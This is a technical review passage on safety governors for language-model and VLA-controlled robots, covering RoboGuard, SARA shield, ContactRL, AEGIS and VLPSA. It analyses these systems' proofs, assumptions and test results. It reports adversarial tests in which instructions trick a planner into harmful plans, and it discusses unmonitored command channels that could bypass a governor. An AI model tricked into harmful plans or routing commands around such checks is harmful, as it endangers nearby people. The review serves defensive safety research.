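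RoboGuard, a governor for robots with language-model planners, interprets rules and enforces them in separate steps. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) gave it three general rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. A language model receives these rules and a map of the places and objects around the robot, but not the user's instruction. It reasons step by step about what the rules mean in this setting and writes the result as a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must always, eventually or never happen. For instance, the formula might forbid the robot from ever entering a particular region.

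The second stage, which needs no language model, translates the planner's proposal into a sequence of logical steps and checks the sequence against the safety formula. The robot carries out the plan if it complies and otherwise has to follow the safety formula.

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with instructions designed to trick the planner into making harmful plans. In simulation, RoboGuard cut the success rate of these attempts from 92.3% to 2.3%. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attempts succeeded without RoboGuard and none with it. Even if the 35 trials were independent, the true success rate with RoboGuard could be up to about 8%. All ten harmless tasks still went ahead, but ten is a small sample for estimating the rate of false alarms.

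Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the second stage always produces a plan that satisfies the formula, whatever the planner proposes. The proof does not cover whether the formula captures what the designer meant, and they trace RoboGuard's failures to the step that writes it. In some experiments, the language model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When they removed the step-by-step reasoning, harmful plans got through in 12.8% of attempts instead of 4.3%. An incomplete map would also cause failures. A formula about places and named actions is also a poor way to control how fast a cup swings towards someone's face, and they warn that temporal logic may not suit cases where the robot's dynamics matter.

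After AutoRT, Google DeepMind published *Generating Robot Constitutions* (2025), which describes a way to generate a constitution's rules from real-world data and amend them automatically. The generated constitutions achieved an alignment rate of up to 84.3% on a benchmark of desirable robot behaviour, higher than constitutions written by people.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini Robotics 2 with a layered safety approach that combines traditional physical measures with safeguards for the AI models. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls from a VLA and asks for human help when it is uncertain. According to the model card (Google DeepMind, 2026), this reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, is itself a vision-language model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Because the check relies on learned judgement, the evidence for it comes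 from test scores rather than a proof like RoboGuard's. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates this release, states that the company's robot models are designed to stop when a person enters their area, but that this is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

### Watching a skill while it runs

A check before execution can be slow because the robot hasn't started moving. Before a robot hands someone coffee, for example, the check can confirm that the recipient is an adult who asked for it, but it can't detect a child who runs between the robot and the recipient two seconds later. Qin and colleagues compared their full layer with governors that stop checking once a skill starts.

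| Governor | Unauthorised requests intercepted | Violations detected during execution | Unsafe continuation after a violation | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Imitation of AutoRT | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Imitation of RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
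| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The 61.3% looks like a measurement of how well the watcher notices danger, but it mostly reproduces a setting. Detection in the simulator is a weighted coin toss. For each violation, the watcher succeeds with a probability that Qin and colleagues fixed in advance for each environment profile: 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The four profiles were equally common, so the expected detection rate was

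$$\frac{0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.9}{4} = 0.60.$$

Qin and colleagues present this relationship as a proposition and treat the close match as confirmation. To address the concern that the result is circular, they varied the sensitivity from 0 to 1, which raised the detection rate from 0% to 96.4%. This shows only that the simulator's output follows its input. It remains unknown how often a real camera or force sensor would detect a violation.

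They defend the moderate settings by arguing that a more sensitive watcher would raise more false alarms. That is true of most real monitors, but they didn't count false alarms during execution. As a result, none of the published figures get worse as sensitivity rises, and a designer who relied on them would set sensitivity to 1.

A real watcher would also get more than one chance to catch a violation. If a violation lasts for ten checks and each check has an independent 30% chance of detecting it, the watcher will catch it 97% of the time. Repeated checks help much less when they fail for the same reason. For example, if the cup hides a hand from the camera in one frame, it will probably hide the hand in the next frame too.

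The watcher did worst at detecting when a person came too close, the violation that matters most for an arm in a kitchen. It detected only 24.8% of these cases because it uses this signal only in the profile for spaces shared with people. Qin and colleagues call this a matter of calibration. Ignoring the signal makes sense for a robot behind a fence, but a robot with the wrong profile will not react to a person at all.

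These ignored cases also seem to make the rate of unsafe continuation look too low. Every violation should be either detected or missed, but detected violations (61.3%) and unsafe continuations (22.2%) add up to only 83.5%. The sensitivity test suggests an explanation for most of the gap. The two figures add up to 79.6% at every reported setting up to 0.6, and to 96.4% at 0.8 and above. The watcher starts reacting to people at settings above 0.7, and people coming too close made up a sixth of all violations, which almost exactly matches the increase. So the simulator apparently doesn't count it as unsafe continuation when the watcher ignores a person by design. If every undetected violation counted, the rate would be 38.7%.

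The zeros for AutoRT and RoboGuard should be treated with similar caution, because Qin and colleagues tested their own imitations of both systems. Their imitation of AutoRT applied the governance layer's admission and policy rules, whereas the original uses a language model. Their imitation of RoboGuard applied the same rules, then repeated the check with force and speed limits 10–15% stricter. The original RoboGuard relies on a language model and temporal logic, and its published tests include no such limits. All three governors each intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised requests because they shared the same checks.

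RoboGuard can also respond to changes between the steps of a plan. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, the robot starts to explore with no people on its map. When it finds someone, RoboGuard writes a new constraint that prevents the robot from driving into that person. However, RoboGuard can't respond to a hand that appears halfway through a movement.

These objections don't undermine the structural point that a governor can't deal with a failed grasp if it only approves plans. Detection necessarily fell to zero when Qin and colleagues removed the watcher from their own layer, and successful recoveries fell from 93.0% to 31.1% when they removed the recovery manager. But these recoveries were also simulated, and even in the simulator the robot returned to an earlier safe state in only 53.3% of cases, partly because some skills can't be undone.

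### Human approval and the no-bypass proposition

In shared spaces, the governance layer blocks medium- and high-risk skills until a person approves them. In the experiment, it blocked every unapproved request, whereas all of them went through when the approval requirement was removed. Qin and colleagues generated the approvals at random, so this result shows that the layer responds correctly to the approval signal. Testing whether a tired carer would still read each request after approving many that day would require a study with people, which they leave to future work.

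They also prove that no request can bypass the governor. For every request $r$ that reaches the robot,

$$\text{Admit}(r) = \text{true} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Check}(r) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{modify}\}.$$

The proof assumes that the robot accepts commands through only one channel, which runs through both checks. A request that fails either check stops there, so any request that reaches the robot must have passed both. The conclusion therefore adds little to the assumption. Qin and colleagues found no bypass in their simulation logs, but this confirms only that their program follows their design.

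The proposition is still useful as a specification that engineers can check on a real robot. The motor controllers must reject commands from sources such as a maintenance tool or a forgotten test script. Even Qin and colleagues' design may not meet this requirement, because one of its modes lets a person take direct control of the robot. Unless that person's commands go through the same checks, the robot has a second channel that the proof doesn't cover.

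The proposition also doesn't show that the rules are right. If the policy allows the robot to hand hot coffee to a toddler, the request passes both checks and the proposition still holds. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the governor can be no better than its policy. They suggest that safety specialists write the first version, drawing on existing standards, and that engineers refine it using the logs.

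A single channel also makes the governor a single point of failure. If the governance layer crashes, all actions halt by default, and Qin and colleagues note that this may itself cause failures when time is short. One such case is an arm steadying someone as they stand up.

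## SARA shield and contact with people

A robot that has permission to hand over a cup can still hit the person who reaches for it. Preventing this requires a check that runs every few milliseconds, close to the motors. SARA shield, a governor for robot arms from the Technical University of Munich, is such a check and offers one of the strongest guarantees available for an arm that works beside people. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) argue in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* that an arm using the shield can hit someone only with less energy than the limit set for the body part it touches. Their proof depends on assumptions about the person, the robot and the limits, some of which are easier to accept than others.

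### One cycle of the shield

The shield extends an earlier one that allowed no contact between a person and a moving arm. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, applied the earlier shield to a policy that learned by trial and error to steer a simulated arm around a person working at a table. The policy chose a new target for the arm's joints five times a second, while the shield checked the motion 250 times a second.

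Both shields repeat the same steps. The shield plans a short step, a few milliseconds long, of the motion that the policy wants, and adds a braking motion that would bring the arm to rest along the same path. It then uses reachability analysis to compute every place that the arm and the person could occupy until the arm has stopped. If the whole motion passes the safety check, the arm carries out the short step. Otherwise, it follows the last braking motion that passed. The arm can speed up again as soon as a new step passes, so it doesn't always have to stop completely.

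The shield starts from the measured position of a body part, such as a hand, and draws a region around it that grows at the hand's maximum speed, without predicting what the person will do. Suppose the measurement is accurate to 2 centimetres and 20 milliseconds old, and the robot arm needs another 150 milliseconds to stop. At 1.6 metres per second, the hand could travel 27 centimetres in those 170 milliseconds, so the shield must allow for the hand being anywhere within about 29 centimetres of its measured position. Both shields represent limbs and robot links as capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap.

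### Why a verified stop is always available

The safety proof for SARA shield uses the same induction as the one for the Black-Box Simplex architecture, with a braking motion as the stored safe sequence. The arm starts at rest and takes a step only if the shield has verified a way to stop afterwards, so it always has a verified way to stop, and once stopped it can wait indefinitely.

The stored braking motion is still valid after the person moves, because the shield checked it against every position that the person could reach before the arm stopped.

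In Thumm and Althoff's simulations, a policy without the shield had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes with random targets. The shielded policy had none, and both policies reached about 65% of their targets by the end of training. About 10% of the shielded episodes ended with the simulated person walking into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision.

In a second experiment, the person blocked the shortest path to the target. The shielded policy learned to go around the person, but the unshielded policy never did and still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training. Each collision ended the episode, so the shielded policy got more useful practice. The simulated person replayed a single recorded movement and did not react to the arm.

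### Free contact and clamping

A rule against all contact with a moving arm makes many handovers impractical. SARA shield therefore permits contact below an energy limit, which depends on the body part, the shape of the robot part that touches it, and whether the person can give way. A hand bumped in mid-air moves with the arm, but a hand resting on a table can't, so the arm clamps it against the table. According to studies that Thumm and colleagues cite, people can safely withstand up to 20 times as much force when they can give way as when they are clamped.

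For every robot link, body part and short interval of time, the motion passes if

$$\text{no contact} \;\vee\; (\text{free contact} \wedge T < T_{\text{free}}) \;\vee\; (\text{possible clamping} \wedge T < T_{\text{clamp}}),$$

where $T$ is the kinetic energy that the link could bring to the contact. These are some of the limits, in joules:

| Body part | Blunt surface, free or clamping | Edge, free | Edge, clamping |
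|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.49 | 0.375 | 0.02 |
| Upper arm | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Face | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The shield treats a contact as free only if it can rule out clamping, either against a surface such as a table or between two links of the arm. It rules out clamping against a table if the hand cannot reach the table in time, if the gap between arm and table is wider than the hand, or if every point on the link is moving away from the table. Checking only the nearest point is not enough, because one end of a rotating link can rise while the other comes down on a hand. If two hands might overlap, the shield also checks them as a single, thicker body part. It takes body sizes from the 95th percentile of the population, so someone has to tell the system when an unusually large person is nearby.

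For an edge near a hand, the energy limit for free contact is about 19 times the limit for clamping. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the arm can move more than four times as fast when the shield can rule out clamping.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The system measures the person's pose with a known maximum error and delay.
- No part of the person's body approaches the robot at more than 1.6 metres per second, a figure from a machine-safety standard.
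- The person does not actively move into a painful contact, so the speed at which the two meet is never more than the robot's own speed.
- The model of the robot is correct, including its masses, and the motors follow the planned motion within a known error.
- The shield has a map of every fixed object against which the arm could clamp someone.
- The robot starts in a safe state.
- The energy limits really do prevent injury.
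- A stopped robot is safe.

The limit on human speed is not fully settled. Two years earlier, Thumm and Althoff took a figure of 2 metres per second from the same standard, and a person lunging to catch a falling cup might exceed either figure.

The shield accounts for the person's speed when calculating where contact could happen, but not when calculating how hard the contact would be. This assumption about painful contact is harder to accept, because it fits poorly with Thumm and colleagues' claim that the shield handles arbitrary human motion. If the arm moves at 0.8 metres per second and a hand moves towards it at 1.6, they meet at 2.4 metres per second, three times the arm's speed. The energy at that speed is nine times what the shield calculated. Thumm and colleagues note that most methods that limit contact forces make the same assumption.

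The map of fixed objects is easier to maintain in a factory than in a home. If someone pulls up a chair that isn't on the map, the shield may treat a contact as free even though the arm could press the person against the chair's back.

The energy limits come from several sources and are inconsistent. For a free contact with a hand, they permit 2.0 joules from a wedge but only 0.49 from a blunt surface. The blunt limits come from an industrial robot standard and broadly agree with studies of when people begin to feel pain. The wedge limit comes from experiments on skin damage, so an arm could stay within it and still cause pain. Those experiments used animal dewclaws as a substitute for human skin, and Thumm and colleagues assume that the two behave alike.

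The energy check has a small gap. Thumm and colleagues bound how a link's velocity can change within an interval when they test for clamping, but they compare the energy with its limit only at the interval's ends. At 167 cycles a second, the energy could rise only slightly higher in between, but a complete proof should bound that rise.

### Speed gained and forces measured

To measure how much the shield slows a robot, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, beside a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of its planned motion the arm would have completed under different governors, compared with running at full speed.

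| Governor | Share of motion completed | Provably safe under the assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop just before the person could reach the arm | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by the arm's effective mass, for a stationary person | 83.4% | No |
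| SARA shield, with every contact treated as clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

These figures are for a blunt gripper, and the shield did equally well with sharp ones (92.5%). The fixed limit of 0.25 metres per second fails because even a light robot with a sharp edge can injure someone at that speed. The people in the recordings weren't reacting to a moving arm, but a test on a real arm gave similar results, with 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for the governor that stops before any contact. The shield's calculations took 0.41 milliseconds on average, well within the control period of 6 milliseconds. Thumm and colleagues don't report the worst-case calculation time.

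To test clamping under SARA shield, researchers drove the robot arm into a certified force gauge that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tried four gripper shapes on five simulated body parts, five times each, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They entered the body part's position manually, so the results support the braking and the energy model, but the tests did not cover detecting a hand with a camera.

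In the free-contact tests, the arm hit a pendulum, and the energy transferred to the pendulum was calculated from the height of its swing. The tests used five energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules and pendulum masses from 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms. In about 145 collisions, the pendulum never received more energy than the limit allowed.

This test is weaker than it appears. The arm can have more energy at contact than the pendulum has afterwards, because the arm can keep some and the impact can turn some into heat. Thumm and colleagues reason that it can't, but conservation of energy only rules out the pendulum ending up with more energy than the arm had. Even in a perfectly elastic collision, an arm with their calculated effective mass of 4.26 kilograms passes only about two-thirds of its energy to the lightest pendulum. They also found that at higher speeds the pendulum received much less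 energy than the limit, and suspected that the collisions were not elastic. When an arm hits a person, some of the energy missing from the swing could deform flesh and cause injury. Measuring the arm's speed just before impact would be a better test.

### From an energy limit to a speed limit

In *ContactRL*, a robot arm picks small objects such as screws out of a person's open palm, so some contact is hard to avoid. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for this and added a safety filter that limits the gripper's kinetic energy to 0.30 joules. Kinetic energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, and they use a mass of 0.93 kilograms, so the maximum speed is

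$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{2E_{\max}}{m}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.30}{0.93}} \approx 0.80 \text{ m/s}.$$

If the policy outputs a higher speed, the filter scales the command down without changing its direction. The same energy limit would allow a 5-kilogram mass to move at only about 0.35 metres per second. SARA shield's limit of 0.02 joules for an edge that could clamp a hand would allow the same mass to move at 0.09 metres per second.

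The relevant mass is the effective mass, which is how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact. It usually differs from the weight of the gripper or the whole arm because it depends on how the arm is folded and the direction in which it is hit. Anything in the gripper adds to it. If a governor assumes 0.93 kilograms when the true value is 5, an arm at the permitted 0.80 metres per second carries 1.6 joules, more than five times the limit. Mulkana and colleagues use a fixed value and don't explain how they obtained it. SARA shield instead recalculates each link's energy from the arm's current posture and joint speeds.

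Mulkana and colleagues also claim that their energy limit keeps the contact force below 50 newtons, their threshold for discomfort. Whether it does depends on the stiffness of the contact. Thumm and colleagues give a formula from the industrial standard for the peak force in a clamping contact,

$$F = \sqrt{2KE},$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the body part. For 0.30 joules, the force stays below 50 newtons only if $K$ is less than about 4,200 newtons per metre. With ten times that stiffness, it could reach 158 newtons. An open palm that can drop away would experience less, but the energy limit alone doesn't guarantee 50 newtons.

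Much of ContactRL's reduction in contact force comes from training. In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the hand exceeded 50 newtons of contact force in 52% of runs. Adding a reward for low force cut this to 13%, and further terms for smooth movement and for smaller steps near the hand cut it to 0.2%. The final policy completed the task in about 87% of simulated episodes, compared with 33% and 56% for two other training methods.

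Twelve people then took part in 360 handovers with a real arm and the safety filter. The force stayed below 10 newtons every time, and below 7 in 95% of trials. (The paper's statistical comparison of objects and hand positions appears to cover only eight of the twelve people, judging by its degrees of freedom.)

These are good results for cooperative adults. Mulkana and colleagues had told the participants to be cautious, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot. They may have needed to, because in a separate test of 30 reaches, the gripper came within a centimetre of its target only half the time. The study also didn't compare the real arm with and without the filter, so we can't tell how much the filter contributed to the gentleness.

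### After the first impact

SARA shield limits the energy of the first impact, but not how hard the arm presses afterwards. A slow arm can still crush a hand against a table if its motors keep pushing. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues explain in *Safe Robot Reflexes* that the first phase of a collision is too fast for any controller to influence, so the robot must already be moving slowly enough when it hits. The second phase is slower and leaves time to react, and they report that most real injuries, and especially deaths, happen then.

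Thumm and colleagues say designers can combine the shield with any method for reacting to contact. In their clamping tests, they used a force sensor on the gripper and a simple reaction that started within 100 milliseconds. The shield's guarantee therefore doesn't cover the reaction to contact, which a kitchen arm also needs.

Stopping, the obvious reaction to contact, may keep a person's hand trapped if the arm is pressing it against a table. Vorndamme and colleagues compare ten reactions to contact. In one, the motors cancel only the arm's weight, so the person can push the arm away. In another, the arm stops for a tenth of a second and then retreats in the direction of the strongest force it felt. A third lets the gripper move freely but keeps its orientation fixed, which would suit an arm holding a cup.

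No reaction is right for every collision, since an arm that retreats from one person may hit another. Vorndamme and colleagues therefore propose testing each reaction in each type of collision a task could cause, and letting the robot choose only from those that pass. If none passes, the robot should stop before the collision.

The induction proof assumes that a stopped robot is safe, so it doesn't cover a robot that stops while trapping a person's hand. Adding a retreat motion doesn't automatically fix the proof, because the shield would have to verify that motion too.

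### Shielding policies trained on demonstrations

The experiments with SARA shield used a planned motion rather than a learned policy. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to a small VLA and to diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations to turn random noise into a sequence of movements. These policies output many short movements at once, and stopping after each would make the arm very slow. The paper's governor joins the movements into one smooth path and checks it up to 1,000 times a second.

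They tested it on a real arm, with 30 runs for each condition.

| Task | Policy | Energy limit | Success without governor | Success with governor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort blocks while a person takes others | Diffusion | No moving contact | 77% | 80% |
| Take a block from a moving hand | Diffusion | 0.265 J free, 0.014 J clamping | 100% | 97% |
| Take a block from a moving hand | VLA | 0.265 J free, 0.014 J clamping | 77% | 80% |
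| Put a fork of food in a mouth | Diffusion | 0.001 J | 63% | 63% |

The governor barely affected the policy's success rate. One reason is that it slows the arm without moving it off the policy's path, so the camera images still resemble those in the demonstrations. Römer and colleagues also withheld the arm's speed from the policy so that slow movement wouldn't produce unfamiliar inputs. With a safety filter based on control barrier functions, which can push the arm off its path, the policy succeeded in only 43% of runs of the sorting task.

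Without the governor, every run violated the safety constraints at some point, and the arm was in violation 56% of the time on average. With the governor, there were no violations. A violation means that contact was possible at too high an energy, whether or not anyone was touched, so these figures don't measure injuries. The governor enforces this same energy limit, so the absence of violations shows that it worked as designed, but its value for safety still depends on the assumptions.

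In the feeding task, the limit of 0.001 joules, chosen to protect the eye, would restrict an arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms to 2 centimetres per second. Römer and colleagues measured success on a printed face with a hole for a mouth, and only demonstrated the task with a real person. They assume that contact during feeding is free, meaning that the person can draw back. A patient whose head rests against a pillow may be unable to do so, and would presumably need a lower limit.

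Staying on the path also means that the arm waits if someone stands in the way and doesn't move, because planning a route around slow or stationary obstacles is left to future work. *X-Safe* (2026) describes a safeguard for mostly static scenes. It transfers between robot arms with little tuning, but its guarantee against collisions is only probabilistic.

### Harms that an energy limit misses

Even if every assumption holds, the proof covers only the energy with which the robot hits a person. SARA shield has separate limits for sharp shapes, but they come from impact tests. As Vorndamme and colleagues point out, a sharp edge that slides across the skin can cut at very low force. The limits also depend on the tool's shape, so if a VLA picks up a kitchen knife, the shield must receive that information before it can apply even the limit for an edge.

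The proof also does not cover a hot drink that spills when the arm brakes. The shield brakes when a person is close, which is when a spill is most likely to burn someone. In the 2022 shield, the joints could accelerate at up to 2 radians per second squared in normal motion and brake at up to 10. If only one joint is turning and the cup is 50 centimetres from it, the hardest braking decelerates the cup at 5 metres per second squared. The surface of the drink then tilts by about 27 degrees, and in a cup 8 centimetres wide it rises about 2 centimetres at one side, even without sloshing. Accelerating at the limit for normal motion would raise it by only 0.4 centimetres.

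A designer could limit how hard an arm brakes when it carries a full cup. The arm would then take longer to stop, so the shield would have to start braking earlier and keep the cup further from people. The same proof covers this case, as long as the shield can detect when the cup is full.

The proof does not cover damage to property. The shield uses its map of tables and walls to work out where the arm could clamp someone, and its energy limits are for human body parts, so the arm could sweep a vase off a shelf without breaking any of them.

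The same is true of a task that is wrong but done gently. A feeding robot could give a patient food they have refused or are allergic to while keeping the fork's kinetic energy below 0.001 joules.

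## AEGIS and safety filters for vision-language-action models

SARA shield's energy limits protect people but not property. Since late 2025, several groups have built safety filters that keep VLA-controlled arms from hitting objects. Much of this work builds on AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *VLSA*. AEGIS identifies an obstacle in camera images and uses a control barrier function to steer the gripper around it.

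### Limiting how fast a gap can close

A control barrier function is a number $h$, computed from the state of the robot and its surroundings, that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. For collisions, $h$ can be the gap between the gripper and an obstacle, minus a safety margin. The filter doesn't wait for $h$ to reach zero. It limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

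where the designer chooses the rate $\alpha$.

If the gripper moves straight at the obstacle with speed $v$, then $h$ falls at speed $v$ and the rule becomes $v \le \alpha h$. With 0.10 metres left before the margin and a rate of 2 per second, the gripper may approach at no more than 0.20 metres per second. At 0.05 metres the cap is 0.10 metres per second, and at 0.01 metres it is 0.02. A gripper that always moves as fast as the rule allows follows

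$$h(t) = h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t},$$

so it has 1.4 centimetres left after one second and 0.2 after two, and it never reaches the margin. If $h$ is already negative, the rule requires it to rise, which makes the arm back away.

A higher rate lets the arm move faster near obstacles but makes it brake harder. An arm that follows the cap exactly decelerates at $\alpha v$, the rate times its speed. At 0.20 m/s, that is 0.4 m/s² for a rate of 2 and 2 m/s² for a rate of 10. An arm carrying a full cup therefore needs a low rate.

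In three dimensions, the filter limits only the part of the movement that closes the gap to the obstacle. Suppose the policy wants to move at 0.30 metres per second towards a vase and 0.15 sideways, and the cap is 0.20. The nearest permitted command is 0.20 towards the vase and 0.15 sideways. As the gap shrinks, the forward speed falls, and the sideways movement carries the gripper around the vase. If the command points straight at the vase, it has no sideways part, so the arm slows to a halt in front of it.

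If the obstacle approaches at speed $w$, the cap becomes $v \le \alpha h - w$. In the first example, a hand approaching at 0.15 metres per second lowers the arm's cap from 0.20 to 0.05, and a hand approaching at 0.30 forces the arm to retreat at 0.10. A filter that assumes the hand is stationary would still allow 0.20.

### From a camera image to an ellipsoid

The mathematics needs the position and shape of the obstacle, which a VLA doesn't provide. The filter also can't treat every object as an obstacle, because then the robot could never pick anything up. AEGIS deals with both problems in four steps:

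1. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements from two viewpoints turn it into a cloud of points in space.
3. The software removes stray points and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the rest. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.
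4. An optimiser finds the command closest to the VLA's that keeps the gap between the two ellipsoids within the barrier rule.

The last step runs 20 times a second and takes about 0.36 milliseconds, under 2% of the control cycle. None of the steps requires retraining the VLA.

Hu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10 per second, and in their model a command of 1 moves the gripper at 0.2 metres per second. If 1 is the largest command, as is usual, the filter does not change a head-on approach until the ellipsoids are 2 centimetres apart. Acting this late keeps interference low but makes the result sensitive to small errors in locating the obstacle.

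### A theorem and a benchmark

LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, in which the arm rarely bumps into anything. Hu and colleagues created a harder version, SafeLIBERO, by adding everyday objects to 16 of the tasks, either near the target or in the arm's path. This gave 32 scenarios, which they ran 50 times each with varied object positions, for 1,600 episodes. They compared AEGIS with π0.5, the VLA it filters, and with another VLA, OpenVLA-OFT.

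| System | Collision-free, gripper can't turn | Task success, gripper can't turn | Collision-free, full movement | Task success, full movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.1% | 22.8% | 11.3% | 26.2% |
| π0.5 | 18.7% | 50.9% | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 68.9% | 67.5% |

(The paper gives 5.7% instead of 11.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, but its own results for the four groups of tasks average 11.3%.)

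AEGIS made the robot more successful as well as safer. One reason is that an obstacle the arm knocks over may hide the object it is supposed to pick up. But success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with full movement. The success rates include tasks the robot completed after a collision, so they don't show how often it completed a task without one.

Hu and colleagues also tried AEGIS on a real arm, in two tasks with two arrangements of obstacles each. The arm hit the obstacles under the unfiltered policy and avoided them with AEGIS. The researchers show these tests in videos but give no trial counts, so the real-world failure rate is unknown.

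AEGIS comes with a proof that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle, yet with full movement, collisions occurred in 31% of the simulated episodes. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it assumes that the system has assessed the danger correctly and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. The theorem also does not cover the rest of the arm or any other obstacle.

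AEGIS removes bad measurements by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the cloud. Even when the cameras work perfectly, this step can break the assumption that the ellipsoid encloses the object. If the discarded points belong to the handle of a mug, for example, the handle may stick out of the ellipsoid.

### Where the remaining collisions come from

Hu and colleagues blame the remaining collisions on misidentified obstacles, inaccurate locations, the removal of too many points, and the unprotected parts of the arm. They don't say how many collisions each caused, but later experiments allow a rough estimate.

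Naming the wrong obstacle seems to explain few of AEGIS's collisions. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) reran AEGIS with the correct obstacle supplied by the simulator, and only 73.0% of episodes were free of collisions. They also changed the control rate and the definition of a collision, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the original 68.9%, but many collisions clearly remain even when the obstacle is named correctly.

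Location and coverage matter more. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) extended the AEGIS approach to five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm. They measured how often the obstacle moved by more than a millimetre in SafeLIBERO's 1,600 episodes. With the unfiltered policy, it did so in 83.4% of episodes.

| Parts of the arm that the filter protects | Cameras locate the obstacle | Simulator supplies its exact shape and position |
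|---|---|---|
| Gripper only | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

Exact information about the obstacle prevented collisions in roughly 10% of episodes, and protecting more of the arm prevented them in another 6% to 8%. The cameras typically misplaced the obstacle's centre by 2.1 centimetres. The ellipsoids have enough slack to absorb much of this error. The filter kept 92% of its benefit after a deliberate shift of 2.5 centimetres and 73% after a shift of 5 centimetres.

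Collisions still occurred in 14.4% of episodes with both improvements. Some were trivial nudges, but Wilkinson and colleagues found a more serious gap, which is that AEGIS doesn't account for what the gripper is holding. The ellipsoid it puts around the gripper doesn't grow when the gripper picks up a tall bottle, so an arm carrying coffee could keep its fingers well clear of the vase and still hit it with the cup. Wilkinson and colleagues' own filter protects the whole arm. Collisions occurred in 23.3% of episodes when that filter ignored the held object and in 8.8% when it took the object into account.

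### Protecting the whole arm and its load

VLPSA, the filter that Wilkinson and colleagues built, doesn't need to guess which obstacle matters most. It divides the workspace into small cells, marks those that contain an object, and computes one barrier function for all of them by solving Poisson's equation,

$$\nabla^2 h = f \quad \text{with } f < 0 \text{ in free space and } h = 0 \text{ on every obstacle surface.}$$

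The same equation describes the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls stay at zero degrees. The solution is zero at the walls, and positive and smooth inside the room. For two parallel walls a distance $L$ apart, with $f = -2$, it is $h(x) = x(L - x)$, which is highest halfway between them.

VLPSA applies the barrier rule to hundreds of points spread over the arm's surface. It also enlarges the obstacles by the spacing between these points so that no unchecked part of the arm can touch anything. When the gripper closes on an object, the filter adds points around that object.

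Fine maps are slow to compute. Updating a map of a cube 2.4 metres wide with 1-centimetre cells took 262 milliseconds, during which an arm moving at half a metre per second travels 13 centimetres. Using 3-centimetre cells for the workspace and 1-centimetre cells around the task reduced the update time to 8.5 milliseconds.

The results on SafeLIBERO show what the extra protection cost.

| System | Collision-free | Task success | Both |
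|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, correct obstacle supplied | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| π0.5 with VLPSA, held object ignored | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| π0.5 with VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed about the same number of tasks safely. The robot hit nothing but didn't finish its task in 39% of episodes with VLPSA, compared with 19% with AEGIS. Accepting more unfinished tasks to avoid collisions makes sense when the robot might break a vase, but less so when someone is waiting for their medication. Some tasks went unfinished because the arm needed to plan a long way around an obstacle while the VLA kept proposing the direct route.

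Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the cameras never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a quirk in how the simulator handles contact. They also demonstrated VLPSA on a real arm that put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way. The barrier function stayed positive throughout the trial they show, but they give no success or collision rates. They warn that an obstacle can move too fast for the map to track or the arm to avoid.

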